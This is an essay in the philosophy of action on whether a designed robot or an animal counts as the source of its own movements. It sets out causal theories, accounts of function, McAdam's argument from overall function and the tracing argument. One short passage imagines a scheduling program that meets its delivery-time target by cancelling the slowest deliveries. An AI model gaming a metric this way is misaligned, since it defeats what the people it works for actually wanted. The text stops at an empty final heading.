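# Whether an overall function can make an agent the source of its own actions

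## What it means for an action to come from the agent, and what a function is

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having it happen to one. An agent, in the widest sense, is a being that can act. Most philosophers agree that an agent must in some way initiate its actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, but they disagree about what initiating consists in. The disagreement matters more when somebody else made the agent. Suppose that engineers build a warehouse robot to clear fallen boxes from the aisles. One night, unsupervised, the robot detects a box and puts it on a shelf. This is exactly what the engineers wanted, and the robot does it using the motors, sensors and program that they chose. Did the robot clear the aisle, or did the engineers clear it by means of the robot?

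Both answers sound right, partly because "coming from" an agent can mean several things. These meanings are easier to tell apart in the human case, where philosophers first encountered the problem.

### The causal theory of action and the disappearing agent

McAdam's *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* (2007) starts with the example of Mary, who opens a window because she wants fresh air. If she were persuaded that a cloud of poisonous gas was drifting past, she would leave the window shut. Changing what Mary believes changes what she does, so it is natural to count her beliefs and desires among the causes of her behaviour. The causal theory of action uses this idea to explain what acting is. It holds that a person acts when her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her body to move in the appropriate way. In the version that David Velleman sets out and then criticises, a desire for some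 end and a belief about how to reach it jointly cause an intention, which causes the movement.

The theory owes its standing largely to Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Before it, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that giving someone's reason for an action means fitting the action into a pattern, and has nothing to do with causes. When a driver raises his arm at a junction, we understand the movement once we see that he is signalling a turn. Davidson accepted the point about patterns but thought it left something out. The driver may have a good reason to signal and yet raise his arm for a different reason, such as to wave to a friend. Davidson argued that the reason he acts on, unlike the one he merely has, causes him to raise his arm. Defenders of the older view have tried to explain this difference without appealing to causes, though McAdam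 reports that the challenge is generally regarded as still open.

The phrase "in the appropriate way" is needed because a mental state can cause the movement that would satisfy it without the agent having acted. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves the climber so badly that his grip loosens, but this loosening is not an action of his. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, and they have no standard solution for the kind that the climber illustrates.

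Some critics think the climber case is only a symptom of a larger problem. They think the causal theory leaves the agent out altogether. On their account of the theory, reasons cause an intention and the intention causes a movement, but these events only occur in the person, who never does anything herself. This complaint is called the disappearing-agent problem. Richard Taylor stated it briefly in 1966, in a passage that McAdam quotes. "Whatever I am, I am never identical with any such event", he wrote, referring to the mental events and states that causal theorists call the real cause of his act. He reasoned that if he literally does sometimes cause things to happen, it seems to follow that nothing other than himself can be their real cause.

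In *The View from Nowhere*, Thomas Nagel (1986) reached a similar worry by a different argument. He suggested that if we think of the world objectively, as neural impulses, chemical reactions and movements of bone and muscle, the doing of an act seems to disappear. Adding sensations and feelings does not bring it back, since "there is only what happens". Nagel meant this to apply beyond human choice, even to the activity of a spider.

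Taylor's own remedy was agent causation, the view that a person, rather than any event in her, causes her free actions. According to Lee's (1999) summary in *Taylor's Agency Theory*, when a person acts for a reason, the reason does not cause her action, and some causal chains begin with an agent. The usual objections are that, because a person persists through time, citing her cannot explain why the action occurs at one moment rather than another, and that naming the agent as the cause explains nothing further.

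Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, blames the causal theory for creating the difficulty. She thinks it is harmless to say that Mary opened the window because she wanted air, but harmful to turn this into a claim about a pair of inner items that push a limb. On her view, an action just is someone's doing something, so anyone who has picked out an action has normally picked out its agent too, and need not look for her among events inside the skull. McAdam doubts that this settles the matter. Even if beliefs are not inner items, nerves and muscles are, and one can still ask how movements that Mary's parts produce count as movements that Mary makes.

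A convinced causal theorist may reject the question, on the grounds that to act just is to have one's mental states cause one's movements, as a heart attack just is the heart's suddenly ceasing to pump. But McAdam points out that people already knew a good deal about heart attacks, such as the chest pain and the link with high blood pressure, and the stopping of the heart fitted what they knew. People also know that an agent is in control of her action, and the causal theory has to fit that. Alfred Mele answers less dismissively that the agent is simply the human being who acts, and that she is there whenever the right states of hers cause the right movements. He is answering Velleman, who had proposed that one special motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, plays the role of the agent within her. Mele objects that a desire cannot deliberate or decide. He adds that in half-hearted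 or unwitting action the agent takes part badly but is not absent, so the "shrinking agent" would be a better name for Velleman's problem.

Velleman and several others took the missing ingredient to be reflection or planning. That seems too narrow, because Mary does not deliberate before she reaches for the window, yet we can still ask what makes the reaching hers. McAdam contrasts Mary, who initiates and controls her movements, with someone undergoing a seizure. He calls the power she exercises basic self-movement, and he thinks that bears and giraffes have it too. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, uses the label "disappearing agent" more narrowly, for an argument against event-causal libertarianism, a theory of free will on which events cause free actions without determining them.

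### Three senses of "source"

The idea that an action has its source in the agent goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, he characterised the behaviour of animals as self-movement, or movement with its origin in the agent. The phrase "origin in the agent" can mean at least three things.

Saying that an action comes from the agent can mean that the cause of the movement lies inside the agent's body. This definition excludes being blown along the street by the wind and includes Mary's reaching. But it also includes the seizure, and it includes a heartbeat, which nobody would describe as something a person does. The warehouse robot's movements count too, since its motors and controller are inside its casing. An inner cause may be necessary for self-movement, but it is not enough.

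Or it can mean that the movement belongs to the whole agent and not just to one of its parts. The disappearing-agent problem concerns this sense, which distinguishes Mary's case from the seizure. Hornsby describes another case, in which a man tries to raise his arm, a neuroscientist intervenes between the attempt and the movement, and the arm goes up. The movement depends on the man's trying, which is something inside him, but if anyone raised the arm it was the scientist, who pre-empted the man's use of his own capacity. For the robot, the question in this sense is whether the robot picked up the box or a controller merely drove a gripper.

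The third and most demanding sense is that nothing outside the agent ultimately accounts for what it does. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, sets out the argument that if determinism is true, events from before a person's birth causally necessitate everything she does, so no human being has ever been the source of anything in this sense. Taylor's theory would satisfy the demand, because it lets a chain of causes begin with a person. Many philosophers do not make this demand. They hold that an action is up to someone when it depends on her choice, whatever that choice depended on.

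Much of the dispute about designed agents depends on which of these people have in mind. Someone who says the engineers cleared the aisle usually means that they account for everything the robot does, while someone who says the robot cleared it may mean only that the whole machine did, rather than its gripper. They can both be right. Their claims conflict only if we add the premise that when an outsider accounts for an agent's behaviour in a certain way, the behaviour no longer belongs to the agent. An action's *causal source* is whatever the action properly counts as coming from. Besides the whole agent, the candidates are its own parts and somebody outside it, and an argument that rules out one may not rule out the other.

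Whether a robot can act at all also depends on prior commitments. If it cannot, its engineers are by default the source of what it does. Some philosophers, following Daniel Dennett, think it correct to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, and they have no obvious reason to exclude robots. Realists about the mind require internal states that actually represent the world, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

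### What a function is

If a seizure and a reach for the window both have causes inside the body, something else must make the reach Mary's action. One proposal is that the difference lies in what the causes are *for*, or their function. This requires an account of what gives something a function, and philosophers have several. *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (Winning, 2019) compares three approaches, which ground function in history, in causal role and in self-maintenance. For things that people make, the maker's intention is another possible ground.

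In philosophy, a thing's *proper function* is what it is supposed to do, even when it fails to do it. The standard example is the human heart, which regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only pumping is what the heart is supposed to do. An account of function therefore has to distinguish pumping from thumping and explain what is wrong with a heart that cannot pump.

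On the selected-effect account, a thing's function depends on its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea for living things in terms of natural selection. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and breed. Hearts also make noise, but that is not their function because the noise gave no such help. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still a heart because it descends from the same line, and it malfunctions because it fails to do what earlier hearts were selected for. The function comes from this history of selection, without anyone assigning it. An odd result is that a perfect duplicate of a heart, formed by chance this morning, would have no function.

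Robert Cummins's causal-role account, published in 1975, explains a capacity of a larger system by what the system's parts can do, without appealing to their history. The heart functions as a pump, relative to an explanation of how the body circulates blood, if it can pump and the explanation appeals to that ability. Relative to an explanation of how the chest produces sounds, it functions as a noise-maker. The function thus depends partly on how the system works and partly on which of its capacities the investigator wants to explain. This account has difficulty with malfunction. A heart that cannot pump lacks the ability that its function consisted in, so one can say that it differs from other hearts or doesn't do what people expect, but it is hard to say that it still has the function of pumping and fails to perform it.

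The natural place to look for an artificial heart's function is its engineer's intentions. On the maker's-intention account, a device has the function its designer meant it to have, and it malfunctions when it does not do what the designer intended. Even a first prototype that has never worked and has no ancestors can therefore malfunction. Because this sort of function comes from a person outside the device, a natural heart would have one only if somebody had designed it.

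The self-maintenance account instead bases the heart's function on what it does for the organism it is now part of. The heart pumps blood to the tissues, which helps keep the body alive, and the living body in turn feeds and repairs the heart. A part has a function when it helps maintain the system that maintains it in this way. Thumping is not a function of the heart because it contributes nothing to that maintenance. A heart malfunctions when it pumps too weakly for the organism to sustain itself, and this standard depends on the organism, not on its ancestry or anybody's plan.

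Winning raises a difficulty for the historical, causal-role and self-maintenance approaches. Any particular thing belongs to many types at once, some broader than others. For example, a newborn's heart beats at a rate that would be alarming in a resting adult. Whether it is doing what it is supposed to do depends on whether we class it as a human heart or as a newborn's heart, and the theories do not by themselves determine which class to use.

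A heart is only a part of an agent, but a whole agent can also have a function. This is its *overall function*, and the functions of its parts depend on it. The warehouse robot's overall function is to clear the aisles, and its gripper is for lifting boxes because lifting boxes helps clear them. The particular gripper, wheels, code and settings that this robot uses are its *implementation*. Another firm could build a machine with the same overall function and a very different implementation. McAdam proposes that a movement belongs to the whole agent when the part that causes it has the function of serving the agent's overall function. The engineers chose both the robot's overall function and its implementation.

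## The case that an overall function makes the whole agent the source

McAdam turned to functions because of a problem he saw in two attempts to put the agent back into the causal theory, one by Velleman and one by Michael Bratman. Both use a special kind of mental state to stand in for the agent. McAdam thinks this does not explain how Mary's reaching for the window comes to be something she does.

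### Stand-ins for the agent

Both attempts develop Harry Frankfurt's picture of the will. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires about which first-order desire should move one to act. He describes an addict who craves a drug, hates the craving, and wants his desire to abstain to prevail. When the craving prevails instead, he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. On Frankfurt's view, a person identifies with a desire by wanting it to be the one that moves him. Gary Watson objected that a person might feel estranged from his second-order desires too, and that adding a third order would only postpone the problem. A review of Bratman's book *Structures of Agency* mentions another of Watson's objections, that people who deliberate think about the things they want, not their desires for them.

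Velleman and Bratman therefore look for a mental state that an agent could not disown. According to Velleman, an agent who deliberates reviews her motives, backing some and suppressing others. Whatever plays this role in a person is, "functionally speaking", the agent. His candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can step back from any other motive and ask whether it gives her a good reason to act. But in asking this she is already moved by the desire to follow reasons, so she cannot step back from that desire and remain an agent.

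Bratman's candidate is a person's higher-order policies about which of her desires to treat as reasons. For example, she might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish for revenge. Bratman assumes, broadly following John Locke, that a person persists through time because her attitudes at different times are connected. Such policies organise her thought and action over long periods and so help make up those connections. He concludes that they can count as her own standpoint, and that she directs an action when they guide it.

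McAdam does not dispute the details of either theory, but he thinks that both start with too sophisticated a kind of action. He contrasts Mary at the window with someone having a seizure, and then adds a man who eats a plate of veal after thinking through the moral issues. Velleman and Bratman explain what this man has that Mary lacks. But they objected that nobody in the causal theory does anything, and a theory with that fault would fail to distinguish Mary from the person having the seizure.

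The case of Frankfurt's addict is like Mary's. He takes the drug, however reluctantly, and his craving has not knocked him out or taken over his limbs. Velleman more or less grants this. He says that every action must be someone's doing, but that the causal theory has no obvious gap there, and that he wants to explain "human action par excellence".

McAdam thinks this concession passes over the harder question of what an agent has to do with a movement that her desires and beliefs cause. Mia, a baseball player, sees a runner heading for home and throws the ball to the catcher. According to the causal theory, her desire to get the runner out and her belief about how to do it made her arm move. Giving Mia a policy or a desire to follow reasons does not help, because she consulted neither, and because anyone puzzled about how a movement caused by her desire can be hers will be just as puzzled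 about one caused by her policy. Pacherie, in a survey of work on agency, observes that philosophers who start from intentional human action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of action. Frankfurt himself had noticed these simpler kinds. An electric shock can make a spider's legs move without the spider's moving them, whereas a spider spinning a web is active, though it doesn't reason about anything.

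McAdam keeps one of Velleman's ideas, that whole agents can have powers because their parts have them. For example, we say that a person digests her dinner, even after learning that her stomach and gut do the digesting. An account of agency must still explain which part's work counts as the agent's own movement, and why.

### Building the definition

McAdam begins with a thesis he attributes to Fred Dretske, that something moves itself when the cause of the movement lies inside it. Seizures and heartbeats also meet this condition, so he has to add to it.

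Suppose Scooter, a Jack Russell terrier, swallows an electrode that sends signals to his motor cortex and makes his tail wag. The cause is inside Scooter, but wagging his tail is not something he is doing. According to McAdam, this is because the electrode is in the dog but is not part of him. For a movement to be something the mover does, its cause therefore has to be an integral part of the mover.

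Suppose a mobile robot has a thermostat meant to stop it from overheating, but a fault makes the thermostat disconnect the motor controller and drive the wheels itself. The resulting movements are random, but for a while they happen to match the ones the controller would have produced. McAdam denies that the robot is moving itself, even though the thermostat is an integral part of it, so the movement has to be caused by the right part.

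Calling the controller the right part explains nothing unless we can say what makes it the right part. McAdam points out that the controller receives information from the robot's sensors, so it can turn the robot when something is in the way. The thermostat receives no such information, so when it moves the robot, the robot misses obstacles only by luck. The designers also built the robot to do certain jobs, and only the movements the controller produces get those jobs done reliably. He concludes that the right part is the one whose proper function is to generate movements that characteristically help the whole perform its proper function, or that are themselves the performance of that function.

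The definition so far is too broad. A robot's working thermostat switches on fans and pumps coolant, which helps the robot do its job. Similarly, an animal benefits when its muscles push food along its gut. By this definition, a cheetah would be as active in digesting a gazelle as in catching it. McAdam calls this the digestion problem and responds by restricting the definition to *behaviour*. He takes the notion from ethologists, who study animals in their natural surroundings and compile ethograms, catalogues of the movements that a kind of animal makes. Behaviour in this sense consists of observable, large-scale movements, which normally respond to what the animal perceives. This excludes the squeezing of the gut and a robot's fan that comes on every thirty seconds, although McAdam allows that a robot might control its own cooling if it monitored its temperature in the way it monitors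 its surroundings.

In the final definition, self-movement is movement that comes from the part of the agent whose proper function is to generate behaviour that characteristically serves, or amounts to, the whole agent's proper function.

One of McAdam's own examples seems to conflict with his definition of self-movement. Dennett describes a digger wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the threshold of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects again. She once repeated this forty times. McAdam counts the routine as behaviour but calls it involuntary, because the wasp does not fully control it. But the mechanism that runs the routine presumably has the function of producing behaviour that serves the wasp's reproduction, so the definition seems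 to count the routine as self-movement. McAdam could accept this and credit wasps with a low grade of self-movement. Otherwise he has to require control as well as function.

### The seven steps

Someone worried about the disappearing agent could accept the definition and still say that the motor controller drives the wheels while the robot is merely carried along. They could ask why movements that come from the controller should count as movements that the robot makes.

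McAdam's answer relies on Aristotle's idea that what a thing is depends on what it does. A house is something that gives shelter, which explains why it has a roof and why the roof must keep out the rain. *Constitutive teleology* is McAdam's name for this dependence of the parts, and of what they are for, on the ends of the whole. He uses it in an argument about A, where A is any standard case of a self-moving agent:

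1. A has a proper function, F.
2. A has constitutive teleology, so what A's parts are, and what they are for, depends on F.
3. By doing what they are for, A's parts contribute to F.
4. One part, P, has the function of causing behaviour that contributes to F or amounts to it.
5. A's nature is bound up with F, so P's function is essentially connected to A's nature.
6. When P causes behaviour in the right way, A's nature counts as causing it.
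7. When A's nature causes behaviour, A counts as causing it, and this is self-movement.

McAdam's main example is an airport robot whose overall function is to move baggage between the aircraft and the terminal. To do this, it has to find its way around obstacles and keep clear of taxiing planes. It therefore needs sensors, whose function is to supply information about its surroundings, and a motor controller, whose function is to respond with suitable movements. The robot has a controller, and the controller must react quickly, because the robot has to move baggage. That overall function also makes it the kind of machine it is. When the controller steers around a fuel truck, the movement comes from a part that exists to serve the robot's overall function, so McAdam concludes that the robot itself has steered around the truck.

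The relation between part and whole is easier to see in a football team, which has no body to hold it together. A quarterback throws the ball, a receiver catches it and runs into the end zone, and the team scores. McAdam imagines a spectator who protests that only the receiver crossed the line. The spectator has seen everything that physically happened, but he does not know that, under the rules, a receiver's carrying the ball into the end zone *is* the team's scoring. McAdam draws on John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate something people already do, such as a ban on walking on the grass, and constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. The rules of baseball, for example, made it possible to advance to first base, although people could already walk from one spot to another.

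A team's constitutive rules give it an end, winning games, and its positions exist to serve that end. A player has the authority to act for the team because of his position, even though he has no physical power to move his team-mates over the line. He need not intend the result. A hockey player who tries to miss and scores by accident may still win the game for her team. Brad may be the team's quarterback and also the most junior member of the volunteer fire brigade, where he has a different function because he is part of a different whole. McAdam limits this account to groups created by explicit rules and does not extend it to a crowd of rioters.

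### Desire and the creature's good

Animals have no designers' brief or rule book to set their overall function, so McAdam uses a broadly Aristotelian account on which an animal's species sets a characteristic life cycle of growing, maintaining itself and reproducing. An animal functions well when it takes part in this cycle successfully, and doing so is its good. A cheetah that cannot run fast is defective, because cheetahs live by catching gazelles. The animal's good thus serves as its overall function, as moving baggage does for the robot.

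The animal's counterpart of the motor controller is the *faculty of desire*, the capacity that forms particular desires in response to what the animal perceives and turns them into movement. Its function is to track the animal's good and get the animal to pursue it. McAdam illustrates this with an imaginary simple creature, Prima, who has basic desires for food, safety and reproduction. These give rise to particular desires, such as a desire for this drink, which lead her to what she needs when all goes well. McAdam insists that Prima does not have to think of any of it as good, because he wants the account to cover animals that have no concept of goodness.

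He also rejects the traditional view that to desire something is to see it as good. People often want what they know to be bad for them, and someone in a self-destructive mood may want something because it is harmful. McAdam treats these as cases of malfunction. Suppose he has had indigestion since his third slice of pizza and the smell now makes him queasy, but he craves the sixth slice and eats it. His desire has failed to track his good. His digestive system, by contrast, may work perfectly on the sixth slice, even though he would have been better off if it had not.

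McAdam thinks the pizza shows why desire is special among an animal's parts. The gut serves the animal's good by extracting nutrients, but it keeps extracting them whether or not more food would be good for the animal. Desires represent things in the world, so the faculty of desire can respond to differences in what would be good here and now. When the faculty of desire fails, he says, the whole animal goes wrong, whereas when digestion fails, only the digestive system does. That claim is hard to reconcile with the slow cheetah, which he judged defective as a cheetah because of a fault in its body. The point about representation doesn't depend on that claim, though, and gives him a second way to exclude digestion. It covers only agents that have desires, so he still has to rely on the restriction to behaviour for the baggage robot.

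### Testing the argument

The argument moves from what parts are for, in its first five steps, to causes, in its last two, and this move seems too quick. A key is the key to a certain lock because of its connection to that lock, but if the key scratches a table, the lock has not scratched it. The connection to the robot's nature also doesn't single out the motor controller, since the functions of the sensors and cooling fan depend on moving baggage just as much as the controller's does. If an essential connection to the robot's nature were enough, the spinning of the fan would also be something the robot does. McAdam avoids this by counting only behaviour, but then that restriction, rather than the link to the robot's nature, separates driving from cooling.

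His best reply is to stress the word "counts". The controller alone sends the signals, and its function determines whose movement results, much as we credit a person with the digesting that her gut does. The argument need not treat the robot's nature as a further cause of the movement. The restriction to behaviour then has a separate role, which is to specify what sort of movement could belong to a whole agent. On this reading, the argument is about the causal source of a movement and leaves aside whether a function can cause anything that the circuits do not already cause. McAdam similarly claims only that his account comes as close as the causal theory can to the idea that actions originate in agents.

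The football team makes this reading more plausible, but it differs from the robot. The rules of football explicitly count a player's crossing the line as a score for the team, and everyone who plays accepts them. No rule counts a controller's signal as a movement of the robot, and the closest thing the robot has to a set of rules is its design.

Some philosophers will think that the modest claim gives up too much. *Agent causation* defends a view close to Taylor's, that people are "not wholly moved movers", and on that view a part's function cannot make up for a causal power that the whole lacks. Hornsby rejects the project for a different reason. In *Agency and Alienation* she says that a woman raises her arm intentionally when she tries to raise it, in trying exercises her capacity to raise it, and her arm rises because she tries. Hornsby admits that this account is circular, since it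 presupposes the woman's capacity, but thinks nothing less circular is needed. That may be fair in the woman's case, where nobody doubts that the capacity is hers. With a robot, people doubt whether the capacity belongs to the machine, and McAdam at least offers a reason for saying that it does.

He does not try to explain the phrase "in the right way" in step 6. He assumes that the causal chain is normal, so his argument does nothing to solve the problem of Davidson's climber.

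Under this definition, idle and self-destructive acts, such as drumming one's fingers or overeating, can be self-movement even though they don't serve the agent's function. The definition requires only that a movement come from a part whose function is to generate behaviour that *characteristically* serves the whole, so the agent's own movements can occasionally be pointless or harmful. When McAdam's cat flicks his tail for no reason, the flick can be the cat's own as long as it comes from the part that normally moves him about.

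The pizza case is harder because the responsible part is malfunctioning. At one point McAdam says that movements belong to the whole agent when the responsible part is functioning properly. If he means this strictly, the movement that brings a sixth slice to the eater's mouth is not the eater's own. At other points he requires only that the part *have* the right function. But a seizure can begin in the motor cortex, which surely has the function of producing behaviour, and a short circuit in a robot's controller can make its arm thrash. If having the function were enough, the seizure would be the patient's action and the thrashing would be the robot's action.

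A defender can escape this problem by distinguishing the part's role in guiding movement by what the agent perceives from its role in aiming that movement at the agent's good. The man with the pizza fails only in his aim. His hand goes to the slice he sees, and would follow if someone moved the plate. In the seizure, the guidance has broken down. Movements could then belong to the agent whenever the right part guides them, however badly it aims. McAdam does not draw this distinction, but his account provides a basis for it, since he requires the responsible part to be connected to the senses and describes self-movement from the start as initiating *and controlling* one's movements. The distinction also accounts for people who knowingly act against their own survival, such as hunger strikers. Their movements are fully their own, whether or not an Aristotelian would say that their desires have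 malfunctioned.

The more guidance matters, the less clear it is that proper function matters. Someone who holds Cummins's causal-role account, which ignores a part's history and purpose, can say that the controller is the right part and the thermostat the wrong one because only the controller uses information from the sensors to steer. This matches one of McAdam's own two reasons. Suppose the faulty thermostat had also become wired to the sensors and had steered the robot safely around the airport for a year. Steering would still not be its function in the sense of what its designers meant it to do. Even so, many people would probably say that the robot was now moving itself in an unusual way, and here causal role seems to give the better answer.

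McAdam makes two replies. First, causal roles alone have trouble supplying a standard that an agent can fall short of. A baggage robot with a worn controller may drop every case it picks up, and we need such a standard to say that it is still carrying baggage, but badly. Second, causal roles depend on what the investigator chooses to explain. Someone studying how the baggage hall stays warm could treat the robot as a heater and its driving about as only a way of spreading the heat. If what we were investigating determined whose movement it was, McAdam's opening question would have no settled answer. An overall function gives the same answer whatever we are investigating.

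The seven-step argument can give more than one answer, because the robot is part of the airport and its function serves the airport's business. By the same steps, the airport moves the bags too. McAdam can probably accept this, as he already holds that the receiver and the team both score. The controller seems to differ from the thermostat mainly in its causal organisation, while proper function is needed to say what the robot is doing and when it is doing it badly. McAdam claims only to describe the standard cases of self-movement, and he allows that others may work differently.

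The argument about the robot depends entirely on step 1, that the robot has a proper function. It has one because its designers built it to move baggage. If they had built the same machine to patrol the perimeter fence, patrolling would have been its function, and the same kind of controller would have moved it along the fence. McAdam notes that some people explain an animal's function by evolution and others by an intelligent designer, and he does not choose between them. He doesn't need to, because the seven steps use only the fact that the agent *has* an overall function. This leaves the account open to the objection that a designed agent's behaviour has its source in its designer, since the robot's overall function is whatever its makers designed it for, and nothing in the account requires that the function be the robot's own.

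## The case that a designed agent's behaviour comes from its designer

When the warehouse robot lifts a fallen box, McAdam can say that the robot lifted it, because the controller that moved the gripper is there to serve the robot's overall function. But the engineers gave the robot that function and picked the controller to serve it. If we trace the explanation back a little further than McAdam does, we reach people who wanted clear aisles and built something to clear them, so the lifting may really come from them.

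The *tracing argument* turns this thought into a claim about designed agents in general:

1. The designer chose the agent's overall function.
2. The designer chose the agent's implementation so that the agent would carry out that function.
3. In any given circumstances, the function and the implementation together settle what the agent does.
4. If somebody outside an agent chose whatever in the agent settles what it does, then its behaviour has its source in that person and not in the agent.
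5. So a designed agent's behaviour has its source in its designer.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of the warehouse robot because the example is set up that way. They fit real machines less well, since most have many designers, and owners use them in ways none of the designers planned.

Premise 3 does not require the designer to foresee anything. J. R. Lucas states the idea behind it in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, which argues that minds are not machines. On his conception, a machine's construction and the incoming stimuli completely determine its behaviour, so "there is no possibility of its acting on its own". The stimuli include things the engineers did not control, such as which boxes fell last night, which is why the premise refers to given circumstances. A random element in the controller would make the premise false, but turning left by chance now and then would not make the turns any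 more the robot's own.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. The first three premises describe how the robot came to be as it is, and only the fourth concerns whose behaviour it is. McAdam's own reasoning is not enough to defend it. If the controller's signals count as the robot's doing because the controller serves the robot's function, then perhaps the robot's movements count as the engineers' doing because the robot serves the engineers' purpose. But McAdam's argument concerns a whole and its parts, and the robot is not a part of the engineers. Even if the parallel held, the movement would be the engineers' doing as well as the robot's, just as the receiver and his team both score. Premise 4 also implies that the movement is not the robot's doing, and that claim needs a separate defence.

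### Programs that rewrite their own rules

An early statement of the argument appeared in an exchange in the journal *Science*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) rejected the comforting view that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, replied that September. He had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did, so he was not thinking only of simple devices.

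Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which Samuel denied that a machine has a will. The "intentions" it seems to show are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. He allowed that a program might change its subsidiary intentions, change the rules for deriving them, and even design a better machine, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. Samuel thought that however far this process went, it would only carry out human wishes and would never give the machine a will of its own.

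Samuel was right that the first instruction has to come from somewhere, but what happens later in the chain need not be what the instructor wished. Suppose a programmer tells a scheduling program to change its rules whenever a change shortens the average delivery time, and the program learns to cancel the slowest deliveries. She chose the procedure that produced the new rule, but the rule works against what she wanted. Samuel's argument therefore supports the claim that the process started with the designer more strongly than the claim that the results express the designer's intentions.

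Alan Turing hoped to educate a machine as one educates a child, but he saw that the teacher could easily cheat by arranging the machine's experiences so that its structure automatically built up into a form chosen beforehand. In a passage quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he called this gross cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". The comparison supports tracing a machine's performance to a person who aimed at that performance and arranged the machine's history to get it. It also implies that without such an arrangement the performance could be the machine's own, which Samuel's version rules out.

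### An operated android and a programmed robot

Susan Wolf asked when it makes sense to feel gratitude or resentment towards someone, rather than view them as a mechanic views a car. Her example, which *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes at length, is an android that looks and behaves like a human being. A programmer determines its thoughts, choices and movements, and stays connected to it to program its responses from day to day or even moment to moment. Wolf concludes that gratitude and resentment towards the android would be out of place because, although it may choose what it does, it chooses only as its programmer has made it choose. It is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of that person.

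*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* objects that such a person is an operator, not a programmer. To keep the android passing for human, the operator would have to receive what it sees and hears and send back instructions, much as a pilot on a ship steers a remotely operated vehicle along the sea floor. Resentment would then be appropriate, because the android's pranks are the operator's. This seems right, and it makes the android the clearest case in which someone else is the source. But the case is clear because the operator is continuously connected to the android. The warehouse engineers had no such connection to the robot, since they were at home in bed when it lifted the box.

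The same text then describes a programmer who writes the instructions, installs them and has nothing more to do with the machine. If the resulting android behaves like a person in every way, whatever makes us think we are responsible agents is equally true of it. If it does not, we can explain our reluctance to resent it by pointing to what it cannot do. Neither answer mentions that it was designed. The text brings design back in with the example of Ted, a paranoid survivalist who rigs a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires when anyone opens his door. If the gun kills the postman, the contraption has acted only in the sense that Ted has acted through it. Its agency is *derived* from his, which is *original*.

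Ted later builds a robot with three guns, cameras and a database of friendly faces. The robot adds a face whenever Ted opens the door and speaks normally to someone. When the regular postman falls ill, the robot, working perfectly, shoots his replacement. We would scrap the robot to prevent more deaths, just as we would dismantle the strings, and we would put Ted in a secure hospital. The text concludes that the robot's agency is as derived as the contraption's. It adds two general premises, that whatever somebody designs and programs has only derived agency and that a real agent must have original agency, and infers that no machine can be an agent.

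The machine could still be an agent even though nobody would send it to a secure hospital. Punishment and treatment are appropriate only for beings that can understand what they have done, and many agents cannot. Nobody would send a bear to a secure hospital either, but a bear that kills a postman has surely killed him. The example does show that Ted is still to blame after he has gone to sleep and left the shooting to a machine.

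The text also considers machines that nobody programmed line by line. If rewards and punishments shaped a program, its agency derives from whoever gave them, and if someone directed the program's evolution, its agency derives from that person. This holds even when the result surprises the designer. But the same reasoning would also apply to animals that people breed and train. Shepherds have bred collies for generations to gather sheep, selecting the dogs that did it well and training each new one with praise and scolding. These collies seem to meet every condition for derived agency, yet a collie that runs wide around a flock is moving itself if any animal is. Either an agent with derived agency can still be a source of its own movements, or the premise about design is too broad.

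### Whether a specification leaves anything for the machine

Berkich (2018) states the worry more carefully in *Machine Intentions*, as a puzzle that sceptics raise about robotics. A robot's design specification completely determines its purpose and function, so why suppose it could ever act of its own accord? The sceptic thinks the design ties the robot to the roboticist's intentions, so that what a Mars rover does merely extends what the roboticist does. Berkich thinks the sceptic goes too far, partly because a machine can gather and use information that its programmer never supplied.

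Berkich describes a toy that shows what a specification might settle. It was a wind-up car that came with notched plastic disks that fitted over a spindle. As a disk turned, its notches worked a lever that turned the wheels, so whoever cut each disk had fixed the route the car would take with it. A second car might have an echo-locator that cuts new notches in its disk when the car comes near an obstacle. Its maker would have fixed how it responds to obstacles, but not its path through a particular living room. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity worked more like the second car. Mission control told them where to go, and they built maps of the ground, compared possible routes by slope and obstacles, and picked one.

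A defender of tracing can reply that this changes nothing, because premise 3 already allows for circumstances and a boulder on Mars is just a circumstance. The reply is fair but incomplete. A boulder is not a rival agent, but something had to detect it and turn the wheels, and the engineers could not do so because they did not know it was there. This matters a good deal to whether a movement belongs to the whole machine or merely happens in it. Under the specification, the rover does the steering, even if it has no control over what the steering is for.

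The tracing argument is also easy to confuse with an argument by Lynne Rudder Baker, which Berkich spends most of his article answering. Baker argued in 1981 that acting requires intentions, that forming an intention requires thinking of oneself in the first person, and that no machine can do this because its rules operate only on third-person information. If a designer built a machine that could think of itself as "I", Baker's argument would no longer apply to it, but the tracing argument still would. Berkich reports that Baker later denied that being made for a purpose is any deficiency in an artifact as such.

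### Dretske's thermostat, flower and bird

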